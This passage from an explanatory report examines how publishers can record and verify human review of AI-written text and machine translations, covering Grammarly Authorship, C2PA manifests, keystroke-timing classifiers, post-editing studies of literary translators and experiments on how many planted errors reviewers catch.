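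Grammarly Authorship reports at first counted text reworded by Grammarly's AI as "Typed by a Human". Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) found in December that such text now counts as "Copied from a Source", while ordinary spelling and grammar corrections still count as human typing. The "Unknown" category includes text typed before tracking began and drafts that Google's Gemini model generates directly in the document. Plagiarism Today suggests not treating this label as proof either way.

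Grammarly can label text "Unknown" for many innocent reasons. It stores its tracking data separately on each device, so if a writer starts an article at the office and continues on a laptop at home, the earlier part becomes "Unknown". A publisher that rejected articles with a high share of unknown text would sometimes penalize writers only because they had changed computers.

The report is even less informative about an editor who receives a finished AI draft. It would label nearly all of the text "Unknown" or "Copied from a Source", whether the editor had checked every claim or none.

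Despite these gaps, recording the writing process is better than asking writers afterwards how much they contributed. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote with an editor that showed AI suggestions in grey until the writer accepted them, then in black like the rest of the text. Participants who received suggestions adapted to their own style felt more ownership of the result than those who received generic suggestions, although they incorporated about five percentage points more AI text.

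### Surveillance and exposed sources

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 people who set tasks, 30 who wrote and 30 who read the certificates. On a five-point scale, the readers gave an average of 4.36 on questions about fairness and trust. The writers averaged 3.73 on a different set of questions, which included whether the recording made them anxious. Some writers were uneasy about being recorded in such detail. Zhu and colleagues warn that recording could become routine surveillance, and that institutions could use certificates as a shortcut to disciplining people.

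The risk is probably greater at work than at school. A student might write a few tracked essays a term, but a staff editor could spend every working day in tracked documents. A manager could use the logs to compare typing speeds or count breaks, neither of which has much to do with whether the articles are accurate.

Grammarly stresses on its *Authorship* product page that tracking is optional and that users decide whether to share a report. These choices protect a student answering a false accusation much more than a freelancer whose publisher requires a report.

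The replay can also expose confidential sources. Grammarly collects text the user writes and then deletes, the names of websites the user pastes from, and prompts to AI tools, and a shared replay shows all of these. If a reporter types an informant's name and then deletes it, anyone with the link can still see it. Users can leave out the replay when they share a report. Grammarly keeps shared report data for 12 months unless the user deletes the data or the account sooner.

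Leaving out the replay is sensible for journalists, but the publisher then loses the most detailed evidence of how the text developed. A newspaper could instead leave its reporting and early drafts untracked and record only the review. It would know less about who wrote each sentence, but the record would still cover most of what it needs to know about the checking.

### What a signature adds

Humanly and Grammarly each keep records in their own format. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with more than 500 members, develops the C2PA standard, which lets programs from different companies attach a signed history to an image, video, audio recording or document.

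C2PA (2025) describes the parts of such a history, called a manifest. The manifest contains assertions, which are statements such as "created" or "edited", and a claim that ties them to their signer. A digital signature makes changes to any part of the manifest detectable. One required assertion links the manifest to the file, usually through a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone changes the file, the hash no longer matches. An outside service can add a trusted time-stamp, which shows that this exact file and manifest existed by a certain time.

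These features would have helped in some of the earlier cases. With a time-stamped manifest from 2023, Zhou could have shown the Beijing court that a record of the cat pendant existed before the lawsuit. In the vaccine example, the AI-shortened article would not have matched the manifest of the version the editor approved.

A manifest can also include the prompts and reference images used to generate a file with AI, much as Invoke's software stored its settings in the image. Version 2.4 of the standard also allows manifests in plain text, which has no obvious place to put one. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes software that can encode a manifest in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting.

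The standard offers much less on human review. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) includes a sample manifest for an AI-generated file that a person later edits. The manifest gives the software's name, the time the file was opened and the time of an edit 90 seconds later, labelled "humanEdits". It does not identify the person, describe the edit or mention any facts the person checked.

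C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) says that a newer type of assertion can record the degree of human oversight, and that a manifest can mark which paragraphs of a document AI affected. A publisher could use this to state that a person had reviewed the third paragraph, which would at least be more specific than a general claim about the article.

A signed record of human review is still the publisher's own statement. C2PA says that its credentials do not show whether provenance information is "true". Software that reads them checks whether the information is well formed and free from tampering, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, also notes that a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. If a publisher's system automatically signs "reviewed by a human" on 600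 articles a day, all 600 signatures can be valid even if nobody reviewed the articles.

Even when a signed statement is false, the signature is useful because the signer cannot easily deny having made the statement. If a regulator found that nobody had read the articles, the signatures would be good evidence against the publisher.

### Timing as evidence of delegation

Software can also analyse when text was added, without knowing where it came from. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, analysed 1,447 recorded sessions in which 63 paid online workers wrote stories and essays and could request suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. Davalos and Zhang called the 194 sessions in which the writer inserted fewer than three suggestions "minimal-AI" and the other 1,253 "collaborative".

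The researchers had no recordings of people who handed the whole job to AI, so they simulated 400 of them. In each, one to three pasted blocks supplied 90% to 98% of the document, followed by some reading and light editing at a pace taken from real writers.

Davalos and Zhang then trained a classifier to tell the three groups apart using eight features of each session:

- the size of the largest burst of text, where a burst ends with a pause of at least two seconds
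- the size of the median burst
- the size of a burst at the 95th percentile, larger than nearly all the others
- how much the bursts varied in size
- the typical time between keystrokes
- the frequency of pauses
- the share of text deleted
- the length of the final text compared with everything the writer produced

They ran a similar test on 219 real programming records and 150 simulated ones. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members that the classifier found with how often it was right when it assigned a session to that group. A perfect score is 1.

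| Kind of work | Writing | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no AI | 0.610 | 0.590 |
| Ordinary collaboration with AI | 0.940 | 0.701 |
| Simulated wholesale delegation | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Delegation was easy to recognise because so much text arrived at once. The largest burst was typically 1,477 characters in the simulated delegation sessions, compared with 242 in minimal-AI sessions and 167 in collaborative ones. The classifier mistook only one of the 1,447 real writing sessions and one of the 219 real programming records for delegation.

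Ordinary collaboration was much harder to separate from work with little AI, and the text grew steadily in both. The AI's suggestions were at most about a sentence long, and writers added them one at a time between passages of their own. AI insertions averaged 68 characters, compared with 36 for a writer's own bursts, but they were larger than the writer's 95th-percentile burst in only 19% of sessions.

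The 0.940 score for collaboration overstates how easy it was to detect. About 87% of the real sessions were collaborative, so a classifier that recognised delegation and labelled everything else collaborative would score about 0.93. The 0.610 score for minimal-AI work is a better guide to the difficulty.

Davalos and Zhang consider this outcome desirable, since students who use AI in permitted ways should not be flagged. They also acknowledge that delegation was easy to detect partly because they defined and simulated it as large blocks of text. Nobody yet knows how well the classifier would do on real coursework or in a newsroom.

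Honest work can also look like delegation, as when a writer dictates a passage, pastes in a template or brings over a draft from another program. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are wholly delegated and the classifier catches them all. If it wrongly flags 0.07% of the others, as in the writing test, it produces about seven false alarms. If 2% of the others contain a large innocent paste and the classifier flags them, it produces 198 false alarms, and only about a third of the flagged articles were delegated.

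Davalos and Zhang therefore propose four conditions for using such evidence. Institutions should tell people in advance what they log, show them the same timeline that the assessor sees, and treat a flag as a reason to talk to the writer rather than as a finding. Before using the system, they should also measure false alarms for different groups, because people writing in a second language pause differently. All four conditions would suit publishers as well as universities.

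At a publisher that allows AI drafts, though, an honest review also looks like the simulated timeline. A large block of text arrives, and the editor reads it and changes a small part. The timeline would resemble "delegation" whether the editor verified every claim or only tidied a few commas. The classifier may help to show who wrote a text, but for evidence of review the publisher needs to know what the editor did while reading.

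Pauses are only weak evidence that a writer evaluated a suggestion. Writers in the study typically paused for 2.8 seconds after accepting one, nearly twenty times their usual gap between keystrokes, but they may have been judging the sentence or just deciding what to write next. Keystroke studies of translators, described in the next section, have a similar problem.

### Recording the checks

An early attempt to record checking as well as editing was InkSync, an experimental editor from 2023. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, designed it to work with any large language model and used GPT-4, which was then among the best, in their user studies. InkSync handled factual claims in three stages:

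1. **Warn.** When the AI suggested an edit, it also stated whether the edit added new information. Correcting a spelling mistake would not, but recommending a restaurant would. If the edit did, the writer saw a warning.
2. **Verify.** The writer could ask for suggested web searches, open them, and mark the edit "Verified", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure".
3. **Audit.** Afterwards, the writer or somebody else could open a view that highlighted all the surviving AI text, with new information in a different colour, and check it again.

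The warnings depended on the AI detecting when it was adding something, which is easier than detecting when it is wrong. Laban and colleagues checked 200 edits by hand and agreed with the AI's label on 97.5% of them.

The researchers tested the system on 35 people, who had five minutes per task to adapt emails for a fictional travel agency. The destinations were Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the mostly American participants were unlikely to know well. The researchers told the AI to include subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions so that participants would have something to catch.

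| Support available | Inaccurate edits prevented or detected |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Warnings and verification while editing | 43.5% |
| Warnings and verification, then a separate audit | 73% |

The tools clearly helped, but participants seem to have done the task without them first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Even with on-screen warnings, participants let through more than half of the false edits. The audit then caught roughly half of those.

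Time was probably part of the reason. Participants in the supported task received about six suggestions each and checked an average of two. A check took 44 seconds on average, so checking all of them would have taken about four and a half of the five minutes available.

The emails were short and the model is now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a professional editor would catch today. InkSync's way of organising the work is still useful, because it directed people to the claims that needed checking and showed the auditor which ones someone had already marked. But the marks did not include reasons, and the system traced only text from the AI. Participants in an earlier experiment had made factual mistakes without any AI help, and an InkSync audit would not have highlighted those.

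*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, September 2026) describes Reactant, a newer tool that records why a passage changed. The writer types an instruction such as "shorten" into the document, next to the passage it concerns, and an AI agent carries it out. Reactant stores the exact instruction, available details such as the model's name, the text before and after, and a list of the words added, deleted or transformed.

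Before saving the record, Reactant checks that the listed changes turn the old text into the new one. Xiao calls the result "verified", but this means only that the record matches the files, not that the agent understood the instruction or that the new text is correct.

Xiao wrote the paper with Reactant and uses the paper's introduction as the example. One instruction to the agent was to add a reference to a related system. A later one was to cite the original paper instead of a paper about a demonstration. A co-author can see from the record that somebody asked for a better source, and that the reference changed while the sentence stayed the same. An ordinary comparison of the two versions would show only the new reference.

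Three academics used Reactant for more than four months, and each made at least 100 requests. One investigated a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student and traced it to a vague instruction, which had also led the agent to change another file. Xiao did not compare Reactant with other tools, so it is unclear whether people find more errors with it.

Reactant also has a large gap for a publisher that wants evidence of human review, because its records explain the AI's edits better than the person's. The introduction went through 62 recorded versions. One was the starting text, 38 followed an instruction to the AI, and 23 contained changes made outside Reactant, for instance by hand or by pasting. For those 23, the software saved the new text but not the reasons for the changes.

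### An entry for one corrected claim

A publisher could fill that gap with a short form. Below is an invented entry for one sentence in an AI-written travel guide.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Draft 3, saved 2 December 2026 at 10:42 |
| Reviewer | M. Okafor, copy editor |
| Claim | "The museum opened in 1987." |
| Source opened | The museum's annual report for 1978, page 3 |
| Decision | Changed to "1978" |
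| Reason | The report describes the opening that May. The museum's website gives 1987 as the year it added a new wing. |

This entry lets a second editor open the same page and repeat the check in a minute or two, which an edit log does not. The version field matters because the sentence may change again after the review. A C2PA manifest could tie the entry to the exact file that Okafor read.

If Okafor had found that 1987 was right, the decision would be "kept" and the rest of the form would look much the same.

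The entry is still Okafor's own account, so somebody should check a sample of entries against their sources. If one entry in ten cites a source that does not support the decision, an auditor who checks 20 randomly chosen entries has about an 88% chance of finding at least one such entry. No comparable test exists for a keystroke log, because an auditor can replay the typing but has nothing to compare it with.

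The form is also less intrusive than a keystroke log because it doesn't include typing speeds, breaks or abandoned sentences. To protect a confidential source, the reviewer could write "interview notes held by the news editor" instead of the source's name. The news editor could then repeat the check, though an outsider could not.

Recording decisions instead of changes also removes an incentive to make needless edits. Suppose a publisher counts an AI draft as reviewed only if at least 10% of the words have changed. A reviewer who found one wrong word in a 400-word draft would have to change 39 more. If one in a hundred of those extra changes introduced a mistake, the reviewer would add about two errors for every five drafts.

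A low edit rate can be reasonable, even if it looks like negligence. In Davalos and Zhang's writing sessions, 93% of the AI-inserted characters remained in the final text, while only 14% of accepted code suggestions remained intact. The writers had chosen each short suggestion themselves, and keeping a good sentence is often the right decision. They may also have been less careful than the programmers, who could run their code and see it fail.

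In the United States, some rewriting can give the publisher a copyright claim it would not otherwise have, even if it doesn't make the text more accurate. A publisher that wants this claim could openly ask editors for such rewriting and record it separately, so that they don't have to present stylistic changes as fact-checking.

A quota of checked claims would encourage reviewers to pick easy ones, because confirming that Paris is in France is much quicker than tracing a hospital statistic. Someone other than the reviewer could mark the claims to check in advance, starting with those that would do the most harm if wrong.

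## Literary translators correcting machine translations

Post-editing means correcting and improving a machine translation by hand. Translation agencies have relied on it for years, and researchers have logged the work in detail, first for technical texts and later for fiction. Some also had experts judge the finished translations, so the logs can be compared with the quality of the text.

Fiction is hard to translate because a translation should preserve the experience of reading the original as well as its meaning. The translation is also hard to review because a fluent sentence may contradict the original, and only someone who reads both will notice.

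### Three kinds of effort

Researchers usually divide a post-editor's work into three kinds of effort. Technical effort is the physical editing, which they measure mainly in keystrokes. Temporal effort is the time spent on the task. Cognitive effort is the thinking, which nobody can log directly, so researchers infer it from pauses in typing or eye movements.

In a story by Kurt Vonnegut, a character exclaims "Good gravy, no!" A machine translated this into Dutch as "Mooie jus, nee!", which refers to actual gravy. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral report in *Creativity in translation* (2022) that both Dutch reviewers suggested "Goeie grutten" (roughly "good grief"). A translator can type that in a few seconds but might need much longer to think of it.

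*Post-editing Effort of a Novel With Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (Toral, Wieling and Way, 2018) measured all three kinds of effort on the first chapter of *Warbreaker*, a fantasy novel by Brandon Sanderson. Six professionals translated the 3,743-word chapter into Catalan in batches of ten sentences. Each translated a third of the batches from scratch, corrected drafts from an older statistical system for another third, and corrected drafts from a neural system for the rest. The researchers had trained both systems on novels.

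| Measure | From scratch | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per hour | 503 | 594 | 685 |
| Keystrokes per character of the English text | 1.94 | 1.76 | 1.49 |
| Pauses per sentence | 15.3 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Average pause, in seconds | 2.24 | 2.56 | 2.81 |

At these speeds, the chapter would take about seven and a half hours from scratch and five and a half with the neural draft. With a draft, the translators paused less often but for longer. Multiplying the number of pauses by their length gives about 34 seconds of pauses per sentence from scratch and 25 with the neural draft. That could mean the translators found the thinking easier or did less of it. Someone who stops for three seconds over a draft may be weighing alternatives, comparing it with the English or just reading.

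Keystrokes are also a poor measure of how much somebody changed. With the neural draft, 36% of keystrokes only moved the cursor. Two of the six translators hardly used the navigation keys, presumably because they preferred the mouse, while another used them more than twice as much as anyone else. One translator needed 59% fewer keystrokes with the neural draft than when translating from scratch, and another needed slightly more.

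Toral, Wieling and Way asked for translations of publishable quality but left assessing that quality to later work. In their logs, the translators worked 36% faster with the neural draft, but they could also have gained that speed by overlooking mistakes.

### What expert reviewers found

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral had experts judge translations in two experiments. The first, reported in *The Impact of Post-editing and Machine Translation on Creativity and Reading Experience* (2021), compared three Catalan versions of an English story: a raw machine translation, a post-edited one, and one that translators produced unaided. A professional translator who reviewed them found more errors in the raw machine translation than in the other two versions combined. The post-edited version had slightly fewer errors than the unaided one.

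However, the unaided version scored higher for creativity. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral also randomly assigned one version to each of 88 Catalan readers. The unaided version scored highest for narrative engagement and for how readers received the translation, but the post-edited version ranked slightly higher for enjoyment.

The first story relied more on action and emotion than on style, and only one expert had judged it. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral therefore chose Vonnegut's "2BR02B" for the second experiment, a 2,548-word story about a future in which one person must die for every child born. Two professional literary translators worked into Catalan and two into Dutch. Each translated half the story unaided and corrected a machine translation of the other half. The researchers then combined the halves into one unaided and one post-edited version in each language, so the same two people had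 worked on both.

Five other literary translators reviewed the versions without knowing how each one was made. They counted a minor error as one point, a major error as five and a critical error as 15. Two researchers had marked 185 places in the English, such as idioms and puns, where a translator would probably have to solve a problem. At each place, the reviewers recorded whether the translation reproduced the original closely or made a "creative shift" away from it.

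| Version | Edit rate against the machine draft | Hours | Keystrokes | Error points | Creative shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, unaided | 62% | 6.2 | 25,005 | 31 | 82 |
| Catalan, post-edited | 55% | 5.2 | 12,294 | 66 | 65 |
| Dutch, unaided | 59% | 7.5 | 19,298 | 75 | 79 |
| Dutch, post-edited | 42% | 8.7 | 8,449 | 221 | 63 |

The hours and keystrokes exclude nine of the story's 123 paragraphs because their times were unreliable. The unaided translators had no draft to edit, so their "edit rates" measure only how far an independent translation differed from the machine's. Compared with that baseline, the Catalan post-editors appear to have ended up almost as far from the machine's wording as if they had translated unaided.

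The Dutch post-editors stayed closer to the machine draft, and their version had nearly three times as many error points as the unaided translation. They also took longer, though they typed less than half as much, so a publisher who saw only the hours might have thought they were the most careful translators.

Both Dutch translators were new to post-editing. They had rated the machine's output lower than the Catalan translators did, yet changed less of it. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suggest that they may have felt obliged to preserve it. The Dutch reviewers may also have been stricter than the Catalan ones, since the unaided Dutch version had more error points than the unaided Catalan one. Two translators per language are too few to separate these explanations.

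The researchers combined errors and creative shifts into a single score. Their published figures follow this formula, in which "praise" is the number of solutions that reviewers singled out as exceptionally good:

creativity = 100 × (creative shifts / 185 − (error points − praise) / 2,548)

The unaided Dutch version received 31 such mentions, so it scored 100 × (79/185 − 44/2,548), or 41. The post-edited version scored 25. The formula gives errors little weight. The post-edited version's 146 extra error points, equivalent to almost ten critical errors, lowered its score by less than six points, while having 16 fewer creative shifts lowered it by nearly nine. A publisher worried about mistranslation should look at the error points separately.

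In a Catalan translation of Vonnegut, a post-editor improved a sentence and damaged it in the same edit. In the original, a character asks, "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" The machine translated "in my shoes" literally but kept the negative. The post-editor replaced the literal phrase with a natural Catalan one but dropped the negative, so the character now asks who *would* be happy in his place. All three reviewers counted the new phrase as a creative shift, and an edit log would have recorded a substantial change where the draft needed one.

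All three also restored the missing "not", but only one of them scored it as a major mistranslation. The others marked minor faults of punctuation, grammar or style. Such disagreements were common. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the reviewers' agreement about errors was 0.22 for the post-edited Catalan version and 0.28 for the Dutch one. They all ranked the unaided versions best and the raw output worst, so the order is more reliable than the exact totals.

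The translators said in interviews that the drafts had constrained them. One compared the machine's text to a corset, and another found it "so easy to be fooled by a translation that is already there". Researchers call this priming. It resembles automation bias, but it can affect people who distrust the machine, because reading one solution makes it harder to think of another.

Translators may not notice how much post-editing changes their work. One translator expected readers to find the post-edited and unaided texts identical, but reviewers were surprised to learn that the same people had worked on both.

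### Adding a second person

A publisher can ask a second person to revise the post-edited text. *Literary translation as a three-stage process* (Macken, Vanroy and colleagues, 2022) examines an English novel that the translation company Nuanxed had translated into Dutch this way. DeepL, a general translation system, produced the first draft in late 2021. A post-editor corrected it sentence by sentence alongside the English, and a reviser then improved the Dutch in Microsoft Word, consulting the English only when necessary. The company paid both by the hour, so neither had much reason to hurry.

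The researchers had no keystroke log, but they could compare the saved versions. In the first 200 segments, mostly single sentences, they found 275 machine errors and classified every change the two people made.

| Kind of change | Post-editor | Reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a machine error | 219 | 32 |
| Corrected the post-editor's error | – | 37 |
| Made the text consistent | 13 | 0 |
| Changed it as a matter of preference | 224 | 492 |
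| Made it worse | 45 | 8 |
| Total | 501 | 569 |

The reviser made more changes, but only 12% of them corrected errors, compared with 44% of the post-editor's. Ranking the two by number of edits would therefore have wrongly put the reviser ahead at catching errors, though the reviser also had fewer errors left to catch.

The second pass was still worthwhile, as it reduced the number of faults from roughly 80 to about 20. The post-editor had left at least 39 machine errors and made 45 changes for the worse. After the revision, seven machine errors and six of the post-editor's remained, along with eight that the reviser introduced. The preferential changes made the text easier to read and would probably support a claim to have written some of the Dutch wording, but they are not evidence that anyone compared it with the English.

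Two people can also create an error together. In the English original, Aunty Alex understands what a boy called Alfie can see and hear, "like when he saw the lady who used to live upstairs". The post-editor left out "when he saw". The reviser misunderstood the shortened sentence and rewrote it so that Aunty Alex could see and hear everything Alfie could, just like the lady upstairs. The result reads well in Dutch, so a third person without the English would probably not have questioned it.

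Macken and colleagues studied only one post-editor and one reviser, and the post-editor had less literary experience than the reviser. The researchers also had no translation of the novel made without machine translation for comparison, so they could not say whether the three-stage process produced a better or worse book than the traditional one.

### Drafts from large language models

These studies all used translation systems that are now old. The DeepL draft had only 55 error-free segments out of 200, and the system Guerberof-Arenas and Toral used on Vonnegut was worse, according to their reviewers. Large language models can process a whole chapter at once and produce much better drafts.

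*Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, 2025) repeated the comparison with professional translators and drafts from large language models. Post-editing saved a lot of time, and the results were about as creative as unaided translations but hardly more creative than the raw drafts. The drafts may already have been good, or the translators may have stayed close to the machine's wording because nothing in it was obviously wrong.

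Readers seem to find recent machine translations good, but not quite as good as professional work. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, built a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 drafted, criticised and revised translations with no human editing. Fifteen avid readers compared the system's translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with the published English versions, with two readers for each book.

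After reading excerpts of about 30 pages, the readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. When they compared shorter passages side by side, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons, a clearer result. They correctly guessed which excerpt was the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases. They were comparing two English versions, so they could judge how well each one read but might not have noticed a fluent mistranslation.

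A draft that reads like a professional's makes a post-editor's job harder in one respect, because it has fewer obvious errors to remind them to be careful. Somebody correcting DeepL in 2021 found an error in most sentences. Ferstler and colleagues also found that the machine's quality varied more within a book than the human translators' did, so a publisher who checks one good passage learns little about the next. Automatic scoring would not have helped either, because every automatic measure they tried scored the machine translations higher than the human ones.

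*The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026) studied ChatGPT's literary prose with 30 professional translators working between Arabic and English. It found that the need for post-editing was especially strong in literary genres, and that ChatGPT had trouble with ambiguity, figurative language and cultural nuance. This fits the earlier pattern, but the study doesn't show how many such faults a post-editor would miss.

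There is some evidence that human editors also move literary translations back towards the original's wording. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found that human post-editors made drafts less literal more often than they made them more literal, but that edits towards literal wording were most common in literary texts. These edits aren't necessarily faults, since a freer draft may have lost something from the original.

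In the same study, language models edited translations by people. The human post-editors had changed 52.2% of segments, while the models overwrote between 87% and 99% of the human drafts. The models tended to leave overly literal passages alone and rewrite the freer ones. If a publisher treated the number of changed segments as proof of review, the models would appear to have done much more reviewing than the people.

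### Harlequin in France

Post-editing is now reaching ordinary fiction publishing. For example, the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning has announced AI-assisted translations, and Amazon offers AI translation to self-published authors. The most heated dispute so far has been about Harlequin's romance novels in France.

According to ATLF (2025), the French association of literary translators, several dozen regular Harlequin translators were told by phone in late 2025 that their current contracts would be their last. ATLF said the communications agency Fluent Planet would run the novels through translation software and hire freelancers to post-edit the French. In ATLF's view, the aim was to make the books more profitable by cutting working time.

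In a milder account, HarperCollins France, which publishes Harlequin, said in a statement that it was "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet, whose experienced translators used AI for part of their work. It added that it had translated no Harlequin collection "solely using machine translation". Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026) quotes the statement.

Both accounts can be true. The word "solely" has the same weakness here as in the government policies that Ben Green criticised, because a quick read by one freelancer would satisfy it. HarperCollins France's description of the translators as experienced is more relevant, but it leaves open how much time they get and whether they can reject a bad draft and start again.

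The time would be fairly easy to check. At the speed that Toral, Wieling and Way measured with neural drafts, a 50,000-word romance would take 73 hours to post-edit. Better drafts should reduce that, perhaps by a lot. But at 240 words a minute, a translator needs about seven hours to read the English and the French once each. If an agency paid for ten hours, that would leave about three for checking doubtful passages and rewriting.

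Post-editing may also save less time than publishers hope. Macken (2026) describes an experiment by Ruffo, Daems and Macken in which it cut literary translators' time by 17% compared with working in Word, though the effect varied widely between individuals. The researchers suggested that literary translators may care more about keeping control of the text than about saving time.

The translators object to more than errors. ATLF issued its statement jointly with En Chair et en Os, a group that campaigns against AI translation. 404 Media's *HarperCollins Will Use AI to Translate Harlequin Romance Novels* quotes their defence of "human texts, created by human beings, in dignified working conditions". Neither a flawless post-edited romance nor an edit log would resolve that complaint. Readers may never learn how a particular book was made, since most romances fall outside the European labelling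 rule.

### How far edit counts tracked quality

The post-edited version of Vonnegut's story with the lower edit rate was clearly worse than the other. But in the novel that Macken and colleagues studied, the person who made more changes corrected fewer errors. Editing time was no better a guide to quality, since the Dutch post-editors spent the longest on Vonnegut and left the most faults.

How much an edit rate shows about a post-editor's work depends partly on the quality of the draft. Suppose a 1,000-word draft contains 100 faults, each of which takes one word to fix. A post-editor with an edit rate of 2% has changed 20 words, so at least 80 faults remain uncorrected. If a better model produces a draft with only five faults, a 2% edit rate doesn't show whether the post-editor corrected them all.

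A low edit rate was a reasonable warning sign when drafts were as bad as the ones Vonnegut's translators received, but it has become much less useful as drafts have improved.

Publishers could learn more by having an editor who knows both languages mark the idioms, jokes and negatives in a sample chapter, much as the researchers marked 185 places in Vonnegut's story. The editor could then compare the English, the machine draft and the final text at each place. With the saved versions, the editor could go straight to the sentence about the shoes, but would still have to read the English to see that the "not" was missing.

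## Experiments on whether reviewers notice errors and bias

Most reviewers work without marks showing where errors might be. To measure how many they catch, researchers plant known errors in a text and calculate the share that reviewers report, called the catch rate. In one large experiment, reviewers for a medical journal caught about three of nine serious errors. People checking AI-written text did better when software pointed out doubtful sentences. Bias was harder to deal with, because most people who wrote with a biased AI assistant thought it was balanced, and warning them did not stop their opinions from shifting.

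### Planted errors and a human baseline

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They sent each reviewer the same three research papers, with nine major and five minor errors of method inserted in each. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so reviewers differed a lot.

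Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Some who rejected a paper may have noticed other errors but not listed them, because one fatal flaw was enough to justify rejection. Reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors, and this explanation cannot account for their results.

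If each reviewer independently caught 29% of the major errors, three reviewers would catch about 64% between them (1 − 0.71³). The real figure was probably lower, because some errors were easier to spot than others, so reviewers would have tended to find the same ones.

The reviewers were not checking a machine's work, so automation bias played no part. Qualified people can miss most of the serious faults in a text, regardless of who wrote it.

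### People checking AI-written text

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) reports a 14-week observational study of five student journalists, with no planted errors. The students could use a GPT-4 tool to turn news articles into scripts for short videos, which they then performed and filmed. One of the researchers acted as their editor and reviewed each video.

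The students made 26 videos, 20 of them with the tool. In the first versions, the editor found 15 major faults, each serious enough to require refilming the whole video, and attributed 11 of them to the AI. The AI also caused 15 of the 19 minor faults. Two professional television journalists later made six videos with the same tool. The tool introduced four of the six major faults in those videos and five of the eight minor ones.

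Some of these faults were obvious. One professional journalist filmed a line about "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

Both groups said they had rewritten about half of the AI's text, and they had spoken the rest on camera. An edit log would therefore have shown heavy human editing of scripts that still had obvious faults.

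The study does not report what share of the faults the journalists caught, because nobody counted the ones they removed before filming. Many of the faults that remained were matters of style or tone, such as a script that was too long or sounded like an advertisement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the journalists deferred to the AI partly because this kind of video was new to them. The journalists improved with practice and criticism, and neither professional's third video needed any changes.

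Factual errors also get published. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used an AI detector to classify newly published articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. It flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely to contain hallucinated claims than those it classed as human-written. This does not show how well editors check AI text, because some of the flagged articles may have had no human review.

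Reviewers seem to do better when they have independent knowledge of what the text describes. A clinician who was in the room, for example, can compare a medical note with what happened. *For the record*, a review of voice software in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors edited AI drafts of notes for patients leaving hospital. An audit of 50 drafts found invented details in one, which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors deleted the error, but the least experienced one left it in. A single error is not nearly enough to reliably estimate how often reviewers catch errors, but the result fits the idea that a reviewer needs some competence in the subject.

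People who miss an error may not feel even slight doubt about it. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-generated text. Their brain responses to hallucinated words differed from those to other words only when they recognised the error. If the same is true of editors, an edit log is unlikely to show a pause at an error they missed.

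### Why omissions are hard to catch

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. Because the test used only machines, a publisher cannot use its catch rates to judge how well people would do, but the results help show which kinds of error a reviewer can miss even when it reads every word.

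The errors in Litvak's first attempt were so simple that the models caught almost all of them. To make the test harder, Litvak deleted information as well as altering it. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

In the harder test, the best of the eleven set-ups, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. All eleven together caught 93, and the seven errors that none of them found were all omissions.

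One paper had originally stated that its authors reported all their measures and any data they excluded. Without that statement, a careful reviewer should ask whether they had left out unfavourable results, but none of the systems flagged this possibility.

All eleven systems missed the same seven errors out of 100. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been less than one in 6,000. This suggests that the systems shared a weakness that adding another similar system would not fix.

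An inserted mistake may contradict another sentence or something the reviewer knows, but a deletion can leave text that reads well, so the reviewer has to know what should be there to notice it. *For the record* describes the same difficulty with clinical notes. The AI-shortened vaccine article that lost its age group and the Catalan translation that lost a "not" both had this kind of fault.

Reviewers may also disagree about whether a missing detail matters. The audit of the emergency department drafts found six omissions. When the six doctors wrote notes on the same cases without AI, they left out the same details 58% of the time. They may have considered these details unimportant, or they may have made the same mistake as the AI.

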